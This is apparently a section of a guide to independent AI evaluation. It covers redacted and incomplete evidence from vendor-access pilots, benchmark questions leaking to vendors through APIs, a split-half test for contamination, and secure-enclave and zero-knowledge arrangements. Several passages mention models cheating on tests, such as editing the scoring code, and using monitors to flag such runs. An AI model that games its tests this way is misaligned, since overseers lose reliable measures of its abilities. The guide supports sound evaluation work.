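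Incomplete records can be harder to notice than a refusal. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the two-day plan, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete set. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators.

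Redactions limit what readers can check. In November, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

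A report on cheating could have the same problem, because the best evidence is often a passage of reasoning that the vendor wants to keep private. The redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, according to Sato, a METR staff member, who said that the redactions did not affect the conclusions. Readers have to take that on trust, so an independent judgement about the redactions helps. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, saw the redacted material, and found the cuts justified on balance. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not give readers such a judgement, because they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

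Other testers usually can't repeat work done with negotiated access, because they would need the same checkpoint, the same raw reasoning and sometimes the same internal tools. Even a tester with similar access may receive a different version, since a model can change considerably in the weeks before release. The original tester can partly make up for this by repeating some of the runs on the public model and publishing those transcripts. If the public model cheats in the same way, other people can verify at least that part of the finding.

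### When the tester's questions leak to the vendor

A private benchmark protects against training leakage only while its questions stay out of training data, but testing a model through an API sends those questions to the vendor. In an agent test, the requests also contain the task's files and the model's attempts to solve it. The scoring program can stay on the tester's computer, but if the model succeeds, the vendor's servers will have processed a correct answer too.

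A vendor can compromise a benchmark without intending to cheat. Logs of the test might enter a training set by mistake, or an employee investigating a failure might write practice tasks similar to those in the test. The next model would then do better on the benchmark, and the tester might mistake this for a general improvement.

Vendors' data terms can reduce the risk. Three common kinds of promise protect against different things:

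| Promise | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Questions going directly into the next model's training data | Staff reading stored questions and writing similar ones |
| Deletion after a fixed period | Use of the questions after that date | Use before that date |
| Zero data retention | Storage of the questions after the response | Processing by safety filters while the request is running |

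OpenAI has a zero data retention programme. Before relying on any vendor's terms, testers should check whether the vendor can still keep requests that its safety systems flag, since tests of hacking or biology are especially likely to be flagged. They should also check the terms of every other company involved, because a router can read the questions it forwards and a hosted search tool may put parts of a question into a search query.

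These promises depend on trust, but testers can look for signs that one was broken. They can randomly divide a private benchmark into two halves, send only one to the vendor, and run both on the vendor's next model. Suppose each half has 200 questions, and the new model scores 70% on the half the vendor had already received and 58% on the other. The margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Unlike ConStat, this test doesn't require other models to correct for difficulty, because random division makes the halves about equally hard. Each reserved half works only once, because running the test sends its questions to the vendor.

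Testers who negotiate more access may expose more of their own material to the company. For example, an embedded tester who runs a private benchmark on the company's hardware could reveal the scoring program and reference answers along with the questions.

### Technical ways to protect both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat protecting the vendor's model and protecting the tester's test as a single problem. A good arrangement should not require either party to hand over its secrets. They discuss solutions based on cryptography and on special hardware. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) study similar safeguards for remote tests that examine more than a model's answers.

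One hardware solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A test could work like this:

1. The vendor and the tester inspect the program that will run the test, and both approve it.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, so that both sides can check that nobody has changed it.
3. The vendor sends the model in encrypted form, and the tester sends the questions and scoring program in the same way.
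4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A vendor could use one to prove that a particular model produced a score without disclosing the model's weights. This would also address the concern that the vendor had swapped models. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can use them reliably at scale. Secure enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

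Vendors can already take simpler measures. A vendor can keep the model on its own servers and give selected testers a separate API that returns raw reasoning or logprobs, while issuing temporary accounts and logging everything the testers do. This protects the vendor much better than the tester, whose questions still go to the vendor's servers.

Strong privacy can also hinder checks for cheating. If an enclave releases only a score, nobody can read the transcripts to see whether the model edited the scoring code. The tester could run a monitor inside the enclave and release the number of flagged runs, but people would have to check the flags by reading at least some of the transcript, including any reasoning that supports the flag. The vendor and tester would therefore still have to negotiate which passages can leave the enclave, preferably before either knows the results.
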